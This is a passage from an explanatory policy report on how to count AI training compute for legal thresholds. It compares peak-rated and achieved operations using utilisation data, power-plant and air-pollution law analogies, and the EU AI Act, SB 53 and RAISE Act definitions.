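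*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives speeds for training DeepSeek-V3 with Nvidia's software. Each H100 averaged 368 TFLOP/s in 8-bit training, slightly more than the 343 TFLOP/s calculated for DeepSeek's original run. Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 systems reached 1,048 and 1,233 TFLOP/s per GPU. The benchmark conditions were favourable because the testers forced the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* also reports near-best-case speeds, using random routing and the highest rate observed for each configuration.

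The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, describes the full training of a real product. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. In pre-training, its MFU was 21% when the run went smoothly and 18% over all the steps the chips executed.

| Training job | GPU | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 608 research jobs, average | H100 | 25% |
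| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark in 8-bit format | H100 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | GB200 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | GB300 | 49–55% |
| Beam, pre-training | B300 | 18–21% |

The GB300 result is a range because it depends on which peak is used. The lower figure is based on the GB200's 2,500 TFLOP/s, and the higher figure is based on the 2,250 TFLOP/s that *Supercharging Olmo-core* uses for the B300.

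The 608 jobs in the first row come from Pedersen and colleagues, who studied a research group's work on a commercial cluster over two weeks in 2025. Utilisation averaged 35% for jobs on 1,024 GPUs and under 14% for the largest jobs, which used 5,888. A separate review of Nvidia's internal clusters found average utilisation of about 20%, below the 35% to 50% that Nvidia's engineers consider healthy. Some of the waste had simple causes. One team training a robot model on 256 H100s raised utilisation 2.5-fold by removing a debugging option it had left on.

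Utilisation near 40% is therefore a reasonable assumption for a well-tuned run, but a poor one for a run about which nothing is known. For example, the shortcut gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Beam's pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens. If the MFU was 18% throughout, the peak-rated count was about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. At 40%, it would have been 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it.

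All the percentages in the table use the 16-bit peak, even where much of the arithmetic was in 8-bit format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) follows the same convention for 4-bit training and explains that the result measures effective speed, not how fully the run uses the 4-bit circuits. By this convention, a very efficient 8-bit run could have an MFU above 100%. The convention keeps speeds in different formats comparable, but a regulator can't use a percentage to convert between peak and achieved compute unless the developer also states which peak it refers to.

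Pedersen and colleagues instead used a blended peak, of the kind described for DeepSeek-V3, to monitor a run on 6,144 GB200s. The run normally mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but the team sometimes switched to 16-bit alone to track down a problem. The speed stayed about the same, but the MFU rose because the blended peak had dropped. The shorter formats evidently did little to speed up this run. In a peak-rated count, an hour of 16-bit debugging would have added less than an hour of normal training, even though the chips did about as much arithmetic in both.

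The operation count in the numerator can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues built a tool that estimates utilisation from sensors on the chip, by multiplying the share of cycles in which the tensor cores are active by the clock speed relative to its maximum. The tool needs no information about the model, and its estimate, like HFU, includes repeated work. One job on 288 GPUs had a reported MFU of 54%, apparently among the best on the cluster, but the tool estimated utilisation at 26%. The model was a mixture of experts that compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the experts. The training software had assumed the full 2,048 and counted about three times the correct number of operations. The corrected MFU was 18%. A developer who had used the same software to calculate training compute for a regulator would have overstated it threefold.

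### Reinforcement learning

Pre-training uses chips more efficiently than reinforcement learning does, because the whole text already exists and a chip can process thousands of its tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own attempts at a task, called rollouts, before they can be scored. It generates them one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it.

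To produce a single token, the chip must read every parameter that the token uses from memory. In a 16-bit format, each parameter takes up two bytes and the forward pass performs two operations with it, or about one operation per byte, which is the figure *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives. An H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so generating one response at a time would use about 0.3% of its peak.

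Developers improve on this by generating many responses together, so that each read of the parameters serves all of them. With 64 responses, the limit rises to about 22% of the peak. The real figure is lower because the chip must also read a separate record of the text so far for each response, and that record grows with every token. Long responses fill the memory, so fewer fit at a time. Mixture-of-experts models gain less from grouping because different responses use different experts.

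Other delays are unrelated to memory. When a model is learning to program, training may have to wait for its code to run. Some rollouts also take far longer than others, and in the simplest set-up all the chips wait for the slowest before the next training step. Reflection avoided much of this waiting with Beam by running generation and training independently, although training speed still depended on the supply of finished rollouts.

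Published measurements of utilisation in reinforcement learning are scarce. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes this stage by its size: more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks on 10,500 GB300 GPUs. If all of these ran for the full four weeks, at a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, the peak-rated count is

10,500 × 28 × 86,400 s × 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The peak-rated count for reinforcement learning is about three times that for pre-training. The achieved count for reinforcement learning could range from a little less than that for pre-training, at 5% utilisation, to more than three times as much, at 20%. The two stages together would exceed 10^25 operations if utilisation during reinforcement learning was above about 12%.

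## Power plants: how far the comparison holds and how energy law chose

Power plants also deliver less than their ratings, and energy regulators have had decades to decide which figure a legal limit should use. Their choices are useful for writing compute rules to the extent that chips resemble generators.

| Electricity | Computing |
|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity, in MW | Peak FLOP/s |
| Energy generated, in MWh | Operations performed, in FLOP |
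| Capacity factor | Utilisation |
| Gross output, before the plant's own consumption | All operations, including repeated work (the basis of HFU) |
| Net output, after it | Operations the model requires (the basis of MFU) |

The arithmetic is the same in both columns, and the last two rows also match fairly well. A power station's pumps and fans use some of its electricity before any reaches the grid, much as an accelerator uses some of its operations for repeated work.

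### Where the comparison fails

A thermal power plant, which turns heat into electricity, can run at its nameplate capacity for weeks. IEEE describes that capacity as the maximum sustained output within the machine's thermal limits, and American nuclear plants stay close to it except when refuelling. No training run sustains a chip's peak. Smolaks expects that MFU will never reach 100%, and reports that anything above 50% was state of the art in early 2025. Nvidia's design documents for data centres describe its systems as running AI "at or near peak utilization continuously", which Smolaks calls a half-truth at best. The description may be fair if it means the chips are almost always busy, but not if it refers to MFU.

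Capacity factor and chip utilisation also fall below 100% for different reasons. Breakdowns, maintenance, fuel shortages or the grid operator's instructions can lower a plant's capacity factor, but often the owner chose not to run it. Some gas turbines run for only a few hundred hours a year, when demand is highest, and have capacity factors below 10%. Their owners could run them far more if prices justified it. A developer whose training run is at 40% utilisation can't add hours in the same way, because the chips are already running day and night. Better software might recover part of the missing 60%, but nobody knows how to recover all of it. A regulator who counts peak FLOP/s therefore includes operations that no developer could get from the chips, whereas a gas plant could produce the electricity implied by its nameplate capacity.

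Solar plants are an intermediate case. They can't generate at night, but they may still reach their full rating on a bright day.

Electricity is also more uniform than computation. A megawatt-hour is the same amount of energy whichever plant generated it, and using a plant's summer rating instead of its nameplate rating changes its capacity factor only slightly. An H100's ratings differ by a factor of more than a hundred, depending mostly on the number format. Utilities pay for electricity by the megawatt-hour, so both buyer and seller have a reason to meter it accurately. Developers generally rent accelerators by the hour, so neither side needs to count operations.

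### From installed chips to delivered arithmetic

A capacity factor includes the hours when a plant stands idle, but MFU leaves out the time between jobs. A cluster's closest equivalent of a capacity factor therefore multiplies three fractions:

availability × share of available time allocated to jobs × MFU.

Availability is the share of time that the hardware is in working order. The power industry calls this measure the availability factor and keeps it separate from the capacity factor.

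The University of Chicago's *Utilization* page gives the first two fractions for the university's research cluster. In the year to date, 94.6% of the installed GPU-hours were available, and the scheduler (the software that assigns chips to jobs) allocated 77.7% of those. Multiplying the two gives 73.5% of the installed hours. With an assumed MFU of 40%, the result is

0.946 × 0.777 × 0.40 ≈ 0.29, or 29%.

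The page also reports 810,100 allocated GPU-hours, from which one can work out the rest.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Share of installed |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 1,102,000 | 100% |
| Available | 1,043,000 | 94.6% |
| Allocated to jobs | 810,100 | 73.5% |
| Equivalent hours at peak, if MFU was 40% | 324,000 | 29% |

The cluster would thus deliver a slightly larger share of its peak than the average American solar plant (24.0%), but less than a third of the share a nuclear plant delivers.

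The assumed MFU is the weakest part of this estimate. The scheduler records that it assigned a chip to a job but not whether the chip did any work, so a GPU that was reserved overnight but sat idle would appear to have been used all night. The university says it has not yet installed the tools to measure activity on each device. At the 25% MFU that Pedersen and colleagues found for research jobs, the cluster would deliver 18% of its peak, and crashes and restarts could lower that figure further.

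Even the 73.5% is limited, because the accounting records don't include the GPU model each job used, so an hour on an old chip counts as much as an hour on a new one. Suppose a cluster had equal numbers of A100s and H100s, with 16-bit peaks of 312 and 989 TFLOP/s, and the scheduler allocated 73.5% of all GPU-hours. Jobs would have occupied 87% of the cluster's peak capacity if all the idle hours fell on the A100s, but 60% if they all fell on the H100s. A power company would have the same problem if it averaged the running hours of its large and small generators.

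A data centre's electricity use also doesn't show how much arithmetic its chips perform. Smolaks cites a forecast from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that servers with GPUs will draw 60% to 80% of their nameplate power on average between 2024 and 2028. An idle server still draws about 20%, and a chip that is only moving data also uses power. A cluster can therefore draw most of its rated power while performing less than a third of its rated arithmetic.

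The relevant fractions depend on the rule. The product of all three describes a cluster over a year. Idle time between jobs is irrelevant to a limit on training one model, because it adds no operations to any model.

### Broadview Solar: panels, inverters and an 80 MW limit

The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) requires American utilities to buy electricity from small renewable plants. A plant qualifies only if its "power production capacity" is no more than 80 MW. Congress did not define that phrase, and Broadview, a solar project in Montana, qualified only under some readings of it.

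Solar panels produce direct current (DC), but the grid runs on alternating current (AC), so a solar plant needs inverters to convert DC to AC. Broadview's panels could generate 160 MW of DC power, twice the limit. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which certifies such plants, describes the rest of the design in its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing and Setting Aside Prior Order* (2021). Twenty inverters could convert about 4.13 MW each, or 82.5 MW in all. The plant's own consumption and losses would take 2.5 MW, leaving 80 MW for the grid. A battery would store surplus power from the panels and could release up to 50 MW for four hours when the sun was low.

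Broadview itself reported three different gross capacities for the plant: 104.25 MW in 2016, 160 MW in March 2019 and 82.5 MW that September. It reported a net capacity of 80 MW each time.

Since 1981 FERC had judged plants by their "send-out", the most the whole plant could deliver to the grid under the best conditions likely over several years. In September 2020 it abandoned that test and rejected Broadview's application. It reasoned that the inverters limited what the plant could deliver but not what it could produce. It was willing to accept a plant that occasionally went over 80 MW, but not one "purposefully designed with a 160-MW solar array". One commissioner, Richard Glick (2020), dissented. He objected to judging a plant component by component and warned that developers would no longer know which precedents they could rely on. Six months later, with Glick as chairman, FERC reversed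 its decision and certified the plant.

The local utility, NorthWestern, which would have to buy the electricity, and the utilities' trade association challenged FERC's decision in court. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the decision in 2023. Under a doctrine known as Chevron, judges then had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright* in 2024 and told the D.C. Circuit to reconsider Broadview. In *Solar Energy Industries Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), the judges interpreted the law for themselves and again sided with FERC. They held that a plant's capacity is the most AC power it can send to the grid at any one time. Nobody appealed before the deadline of December 8, 2025, according to LexBlog (2025), so the ruling is final.

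All three judges rejected the 160 MW figure because PURPA refers to the capacity of a "facility", and the panels are only one part of it. They split over the battery. On a sunny day, the plant could send 80 MW to the grid and 50 MW to the battery at once. Judge Walker, in dissent, counted both, for a total of 130 MW, because he read the law as limiting production, not delivery. The majority answered that stored power can reach the grid only when the inverters have spare capacity, so the plant can never send out more than 80 MW. Walker accepted that his reading has an odd consequence. The same panels and inverters would qualify without a battery, although such a plant would waste up to half its potential output.

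The utilities' objection becomes easier to understand when one looks at the amount of electricity. FERC estimated that the battery would raise the plant's capacity factor from 25–30% to 35–40%. For an 80 MW plant, that is an increase from about 175,000–210,000 MWh a year to 245,000–280,000 MWh. NorthWestern would have to buy all of it, but the legal capacity would stay the same, because the limit "is keyed to power and not capacity factor", as the D.C. Circuit put it. (Walker takes the same percentages as shares of what the panels could generate, which would mean twice as much electricity. Judges, too, can lose track of a denominator.)

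A cluster resembles Broadview in that its chips can have far more capacity than the rest of the system can use. The send-out test, applied to a cluster, would give the highest rate the whole system could reach on a real job, rather than the chips' combined peak or their average achieved rate. That highest rate is close to the Rmax that supercomputer centres measure.

But an inverter has a fixed maximum that an inspector can read off the equipment. The limit a network places on a cluster changes with the job and the software, and may almost disappear for work that needs little communication between chips. The laws also have different purposes. The judges relied partly on Congress's wish to encourage small renewable plants, which favoured the lower figure. Legislators who set a compute threshold want to find systems that might be dangerous, and a court could take that as a reason to prefer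 the higher figure.

The stronger lesson is that a statute should say how to count. Broadview applied for certification in September 2019 and waited more than six years for a final answer, during which FERC decided the question both ways. Since *Loper Bright*, federal agencies have less freedom to settle such questions themselves. Bracewell's *DC Circuit Charts Path On FERC Orders In Loper Bright Era* (2025) points out that the Broadview case was the first in which the D.C. Circuit applied the new approach to a FERC order. If Congress passed a compute limit without saying how to count, judges would probably choose between peak and achieved compute, whatever the agency preferred. *Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, however, so it doesn't directly affect California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act.

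Broadview was also one of four similar projects in a complex that could deliver 620 MW, nearly eight times the limit. FERC assessed it separately because it was more than a mile from the others. So rules about which machines to count together can matter more than the choice between rated and actual output, and a company could split a computing cluster between buildings just as easily.

### Potential to emit: assume the maximum unless the law forbids it

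American air-pollution law starts from the most a plant could emit. Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a major source of pollution in an area with acceptable air. *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, defines a major source as one that emits, or has the "potential to emit", at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. For certain industries, such as steel mills and large fossil-fuel power stations, the threshold is 100 tons. Potential to emit means the most a plant could emit given its physical and operational design. A restriction on its hours or fuel lowers the figure only if the federal government can enforce the restriction.

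Take an engine that emits 60 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour, at a site with the 250-ton threshold. Running all year, it would emit

60 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 263 tons.

The owner's plan to run the engine for only 4,000 hours, which would produce 120 tons, doesn't lower its potential emissions. If the owner accepts an enforceable limit of 8,000 hours, the potential falls to 240 tons and the engine is no longer a major source. States can vary the condition. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Potential to Emit* rule also recognises limits that a state or local agency can enforce in practice.

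Companies have good reason to stay below the threshold, because permits for minor sources are quicker to get. Data centres and their energy suppliers often rely on these permits, according to S&P Global. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* directs builders to guidance on conditions that legally keep a plant below the threshold.

The rules treat existing equipment differently. When a company alters a major plant, it has to work out whether emissions will rise significantly. It compares a unit's past emissions with its potential emissions if the unit is new, or with a forecast of its actual emissions if the unit is existing. A unit counts as new until two years after it first operated, so the company switches from potential emissions to a forecast once the unit has a record to base one on. If emissions then rise significantly, the change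 counts as a major modification even if the company forecast that they wouldn't.

This approach would suit a planned training run quite well. A developer with a record of earlier runs could forecast the achieved count from its past utilisation, and one without a record would have to use the peak. Either way, the operations performed would override the forecast once the run was under way.

An emergency generator could in theory run for all 8,760 hours of the year, but its owner uses it only when the grid fails. In 1995 EPA recommended calculating its potential to emit from 500 hours of operation instead, as the Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *Calculating Potential to Emit (PTE) for Emergency Generator* explains. EPA reasoned that the longest likely outage time in a year can be estimated and is outside the owner's control. If the engine in the example were an emergency generator,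 its potential to emit would fall from 263 tons to 15.

EPA still uses the 500-hour figure for data centres, but energy policy can change how often their generators run. During hot weather in 2026, the Department of Energy issued emergency orders. Some directed grid operators to have data centres run their backup generators as a last resort before the highest level of grid emergency. EPA counts those hours as emergency operation and doesn't limit them while an order lasts. A realistic maximum can therefore go out of date even if the machine stays the same.

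Suppose a regulator applied this approach to the cluster in the first worked example, which has a peak of 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Running at peak all year, it would perform

2 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 31,536,000 s ≈ 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The regulator would presume that the owner could train a model above 10^25 FLOP, unless the owner accepted an enforceable limit. A 50-day limit on training any model would be enough, because 50 days at peak come to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The owner would not have to prove anything about utilisation.

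Such a limit would be harder to enforce than one on an engine. An inspector can check an engine's hour meter or fuel bills, but a developer can save a half-trained model on day 50 and resume training the next day as a new job or on another cluster. The limit would have to cover every job and cluster used to train the model. Air rules count tons per year, but a yearly total is less meaningful for compute because a training run that continues into a new year is still the same run.

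A regulator could also apply the idea behind the 500 hours to clusters and rate them at a realistic maximum, say 60% of peak, since no large run reaches 100%. But EPA could rely on power cuts being outside the owner's control, whereas developers can raise utilisation with better software, as Korthikanti and colleagues did. A realistic maximum for compute would therefore need regular revision, and the dense peak in the relevant number format would remain the only safe ceiling.

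### Emissions trading: rated entry, measured obligation

Regulators don't have to use the same figure throughout a rule. *Calculating Potential to Emit for Emergency Backup Power Generators* (2019), from California's Bay Area Air Quality Management District, has officials add 100 hours of emergency operation a year to a generator's permitted hours for testing and reliability when deciding whether a project needs certain permits. They leave those 100 hours out when calculating how much pollution the owner must offset elsewhere, because offsets are permanent reductions and an emergency may never happen.

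Federal reporting rules also distinguish between potential and actual emissions. According to a table that the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, for most pollutants a plant's potential to emit determines whether it has to report, but the emissions it reports should be actual tons. For lead, the threshold is also based on actual emissions.

The EU's Emissions Trading System applies the idea on a much larger scale. *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003) covers sites whose combustion units have a total rated thermal input above 20 MW. Rated thermal input is the maximum rate at which the equipment is rated to take in energy from fuel. It measures capacity, so an official can establish it before the equipment runs. Once a site is in the system, its operator must monitor its emissions and have them verified. The operator must then surrender enough allowances to cover each calendar year's emissions,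 at one allowance per tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases.

Burning natural gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh of heat, and that figure is enough to compare three sites with one boiler each.

| Boiler's rated input | Hours at full output | Emissions (tonnes) | In the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 8,760 | 43,800 | Yes |
| 25 MW | 1,000 | 5,000 | Yes |
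| 19 MW | 8,760 | 33,300 | No |

The two larger boilers have the same rating, but the operator of the first needs almost nine times as many allowances. Measuring emissions therefore corrects for differences in use among boilers in the scheme, but not for mistakes about which boilers to include. The 19 MW boiler emits more than six times as much as the lightly used 25 MW one, yet its operator needs no allowances.

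The directive also lets an operator keep a site in the system if it changes its production process to reduce emissions and the site falls to the 20 MW limit or below. The site may stay until the end of the current five-year period or the next one. Operators presumably value this option because they can receive free allowances while in the system and would otherwise lose them by reducing emissions.

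A compute rule could copy this structure by using peak FLOP/s to decide which clusters an authority should know about, and operations performed to decide what duties their users have. An authority could apply the first test before a cluster opened, without forecasting how heavily it would be used. The second test would impose no duties for an idle cluster, because no model would have been trained on it.

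The second half of the comparison is less secure. An operator can calculate emissions from the amount and type of fuel burned, and suppliers' invoices provide a check. To check an achieved count, an outsider needs details of the model and its training that developers usually keep secret. Errors also have different consequences. An operator that understates emissions by 5% surrenders 5% too few allowances, but a developer whose true count is just above 10^25 FLOP could make the same error and appear to escape every duty that depends on the threshold.

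Carbon dioxide also differs from training compute because the climate responds to total emissions, whether they come from one chimney or ten. Charging for each tonne therefore makes sense. A charge on a cluster's total operations would treat ten models trained with 10^24 FLOP each the same as one trained with 10^25, but regulators set their thresholds because they expect the single large model to be more capable.

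The directive places its duties on whoever operates or controls the site, and that operator normally has both the boiler and the fuel records. In AI, the hardware and the records of its use often belong to different companies. A cloud provider may own the cluster and know its peak, while only the customer renting the chips knows how many operations went into the model.

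## Training-run thresholds: the argument for counting operations performed

The EU's AI Act places the duties tied to training compute on the provider, the company that develops a model or has it developed. The provider usually also has the best record of the operations that went into the model. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act does not specify how to count these operations, but an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) does.

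The guidelines are not law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider that follows the guidelines is in much the same position as Broadview was when it relied on FERC's precedents.

### How the Commission counts

Providers may use any method, as long as they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The annex describes two methods. One starts from the model's architecture and counts its operations, for example with the familiar shortcut of six operations per parameter per token. The other starts from the hardware:

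C = N × L × H × U,

where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak FLOP/s of each chip and U the average "GPU utilisation".

Because H is a peak rate, the formula can look like a rule about capacity. But if U is the share of that same peak which the run achieved, then U equals the achieved rate divided by H, and

C = N × L × H × (achieved FLOP/s ÷ H) = N × L × achieved FLOP/s.

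The peak cancels out of the EU formula, because a provider that chose a peak twice as high would find a utilisation half as high and report the same total. The formula therefore gives the number of operations performed.

This depends on what "GPU utilisation" means, which the annex doesn't define. There are good reasons to read it as a share of peak performance. The Commission offers the two methods as alternative ways to arrive at the same quantity, and they agree only if utilisation is read this way. Its worked examples assume a utilisation of 50%, which would be strangely low if it meant the share of time the chips were busy. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, uses the same formula and defines U as throughput achieved, as a percentage of theoretical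 peak performance.

Two more rules in the annex support counting operations performed. Providers must count all operations equally, whatever the number format, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. They may also leave out recomputation done to save memory, so U should be MFU and not HFU, which includes it. In practice, the 30% margin makes this distinction less important. Full recomputation adds a third to the total, so a provider that included it by mistake would be off by 25% of its reported figure, which is within the margin.

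The 30% margin is too small to cover a peak-rated count. Such a count would be within 30% of the true figure only if utilisation was at least 70%, and no large run described so far has come close to that.

The European Commission's first draft, the April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, was stricter than the final version in some respects. It presumed approximations to be valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%. The six-operation shortcut would have exceeded that limit for Llama 3.1 405B, where it is about 6% too low because it omits attention. The draft also told providers to average H across number formats if a run used several. The final version averages H only across types of chip and leaves a provider that trains in mixed precision to choose a peak. This choice does not distort the result as long as U refers to the same peak.

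The annex does not seem to have changed since. In May 2026 the Commission's guidelines page still offered only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), written after that summer's amendments to the Act, still gives 10^23 FLOP as the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. Pressure for a revision has mostly concerned the level of the 10^25 threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update it.

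### Getting U wrong

DeepSeek-V3 shows how large the error can be if a provider fills in the formula carelessly. The table applies the model's average pre-training speed, about 343 TFLOP/s per chip, to all 1.004 × 10^10 chip-seconds of training. The last two rows assume that a monitoring tool showed the chips as busy 95% of the time.

| Peak used for H | Figure used for U | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
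| 16-bit | 34.7%, share of 16-bit peak | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 17.3%, share of 8-bit peak | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit | 17.3%, share of 8-bit peak | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 34.7%, share of 16-bit peak | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit | 95%, time busy | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 95%, time busy | 1.9 × 10^25 |

Only the first two rows are right. Each of the others uses a real datasheet peak and a percentage that an engineer might reasonably call utilisation, yet the highest result is eleven times the lowest, and the last row puts the model over the EU threshold. When U is the percentage of time the hardware is busy, the formula gives a result close to a peak-rated count.

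Erben and colleagues come close to the mistake in the fourth row. Standard monitoring tools can't separate two jobs that share a chip, such as 16-bit training and 8-bit inference (running a finished model). For such cases, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak of the shortest format, and accept that this may overestimate the total. The overestimate disappears if the provider also converts U to that peak, a step they don't mention.

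A provider also has to average U over the same hours it counts in L. Meta's MFU of 41% for Llama 3.1 405B leaves out interruptions, but the GPU-hours seem to include them. Combining the two would overstate the total by about 11%, which is well within the Commission's margin.

### Model B: a guess that decides the answer

The annex includes eight unnamed models that the Commission used to choose the 10^23 threshold. Model B generates images and has one billion parameters. Its developer disclosed that training took 200,000 hours on A100 chips but apparently gave no utilisation, so the Commission assumed 50%. It also rounded the A100's peak to 300 TFLOP/s. The peak-rated count is

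200,000 × 3,600 s × 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP,

and half of that is 1.1 × 10^23, just over the line. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 8.6 × 10^22, just under it. The break-even point is about 46%.

Nothing in the annex supports 50% over 40%. Both are plausible for a well-tuned run on A100s, and a less careful team could have been well below either. The error margin doesn't settle the matter, because each estimate is within 30% of the other. A provider could report either figure in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about whether its model meets the criterion. (The Commission's own rounded answer is 10^23, which strictly speaking is not "greater than" 10^23.)

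This uncertainty has modest consequences here because the 10^23 criterion is only indicative and the Commission also considers what a model can do. It would matter more at 10^25. A provider that assumes 40% utilization stays within the 30% margin if the true figure is between 28% and 52%, so a run reported at 9 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.17 × 10^25.

A rough estimate of utilisation is sometimes enough to tell whether a model is over the threshold. Training the language model Model H took 370,000 H100 hours, which is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations under the same assumption of 50% utilisation. Utilisation would have to be below 8% for the total to fall under the threshold.

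Model B's developer could supply the missing information, because it knows how many images the model processed and how many operations each one took. The legal duty falls on the developer, which doesn't have to guess U as outsiders do.

### The American laws

The American thresholds are ten times higher than the EU's. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The New York State Senate's text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same phrase. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

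| Rule | What counts towards the threshold | Counting method |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | Computation used for training, in floating-point operations | Non-binding guidelines |
| SB 53, 10^26 | Integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | None in the definition |
| RAISE Act, 10^26 | The same as SB 53 | None in the definition |
| Executive Order 14110, 10^26 (revoked) | Integer or floating-point operations | None; left to the Commerce Department |

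Integer operations work on whole numbers. Counting them toward a threshold closes a small gap, because a developer could otherwise argue that training in an integer format uses no floating-point operations. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations.

All three American texts set their thresholds in operations, so the better reading is that they exclude the time a chip sits idle, when it performs none. Their phrase "quantity of computing power" is unfortunate because, in everyday use, a machine has computing power whether or not anyone uses it. A lawyer could argue that a developer who reserves 2,000 chips for 90 days has "used" all of their computing power, even if some sat idle.

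The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) supports that reading. The order set a limit on clusters' "theoretical maximum computing capacity", but a few lines earlier it referred to the computing power used to train models, without mentioning a maximum. The drafters evidently knew how to write a capacity rule when they wanted one. California and New York adopted the order's wording for models, so a court might well interpret their laws the same way. But this is an inference from a revoked order, and a sentence in each law stating what to count would be safer.

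### The argument from capability

The argument for counting operations performed has three premises: the threshold is a proxy for a model's capability, capability depends on the operations used to train the model, and unused capacity contributes no operations. If all three are true, unused capacity should not be counted.

The first premise is well supported in the EU, because Article 51(2) is explicitly a presumption about capabilities. It is less certain elsewhere, since a compute threshold can also serve to single out rich companies and spare small ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* recounts that New York's original bill combined the 10^26 threshold with a requirement that the compute had cost more than $100 million. Developers pay for chips by the hour, however many operations the chips perform, so for a given type of chip,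 cost follows peak compute more closely than achieved compute. This is a reason to prefer peak compute if the threshold is meant to measure resources. New York's final law dropped the cost test and adopted California's definition.

The evidence for the second premise comes from scaling laws, which researchers fitted to achieved compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues related a model's loss to its training compute, which they calculated from the number of parameters and the amount of text, not from chip ratings. Nobody has shown a comparable relationship between capability and peak-rated counts, and there is no reason to expect a better one, since dividing achieved compute by each run's utilisation to get the peak-rated count would only add noise.

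The relationship is still loose, partly because some stages of training produce more improvement per operation than others. Erben and colleagues give the example of preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This stage can noticeably improve particular skills, but for one model with 405 billion parameters it took only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute. Such cases weaken any compute threshold, so they are no reason to prefer the peak-rated count, which has a further weakness.

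Number formats are a harder test for counting operations, because a 16-bit operation may contribute more than an 8-bit one and so deserve more weight. Erben and colleagues reply that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit numbers. That supports the Commission's rule of counting all formats equally, at least for the formats in common use, but it is weaker evidence for 4-bit training, where rounding errors are much larger.

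Erben and colleagues depart from this rule only for BitNet, an experimental design that stores each parameter in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. They suggest lowering the usual six operations per parameter per token to 0.16 for such models, dividing six by 38.3, the factor by which BitNet reduces the energy of each operation. But an addition that uses little energy is still an operation, so a regulator who adopted the adjustment would be measuring energy for one kind of model and operations for all the others.

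The third premise is close to a truism, since an idle arithmetic unit changes no parameters. Applied consistently, it also excludes operations that only recompute earlier results, because they add nothing to what the model learns. The Commission is therefore right to leave recomputation out. The argument supports counting the operations that the model's training required, although "operations performed" is a convenient name for the achieved count.

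Switching measures now would also have a practical drawback, because applying the 10^23 threshold to peak-rated counts would in effect lower it. The Commission chose that number by looking at eight models, and it estimated achieved operations for all of them, six from their architecture and two from hardware with an assumed utilisation. Model A, another language model on the list, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If its developer reached 40% utilisation, its peak-rated count was 1.9 × 10^23, which is above the threshold.

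### One model, two clusters

Suppose two companies train identical models on identical data, and each model needs 6 × 10^24 operations. The first company has good software and a fast network and reaches 60% utilisation, while the second reaches 30%.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Operations the model requires | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Utilisation | 60% | 30% |
| Peak-rated count | 1 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |

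Both models are below the EU threshold by achieved compute. By peak-rated compute, the first is exactly at the threshold, not above it, and the second is at twice the threshold. The models are equally capable and dangerous, so a law that treats them differently is regulating the quality of the companies' engineering.

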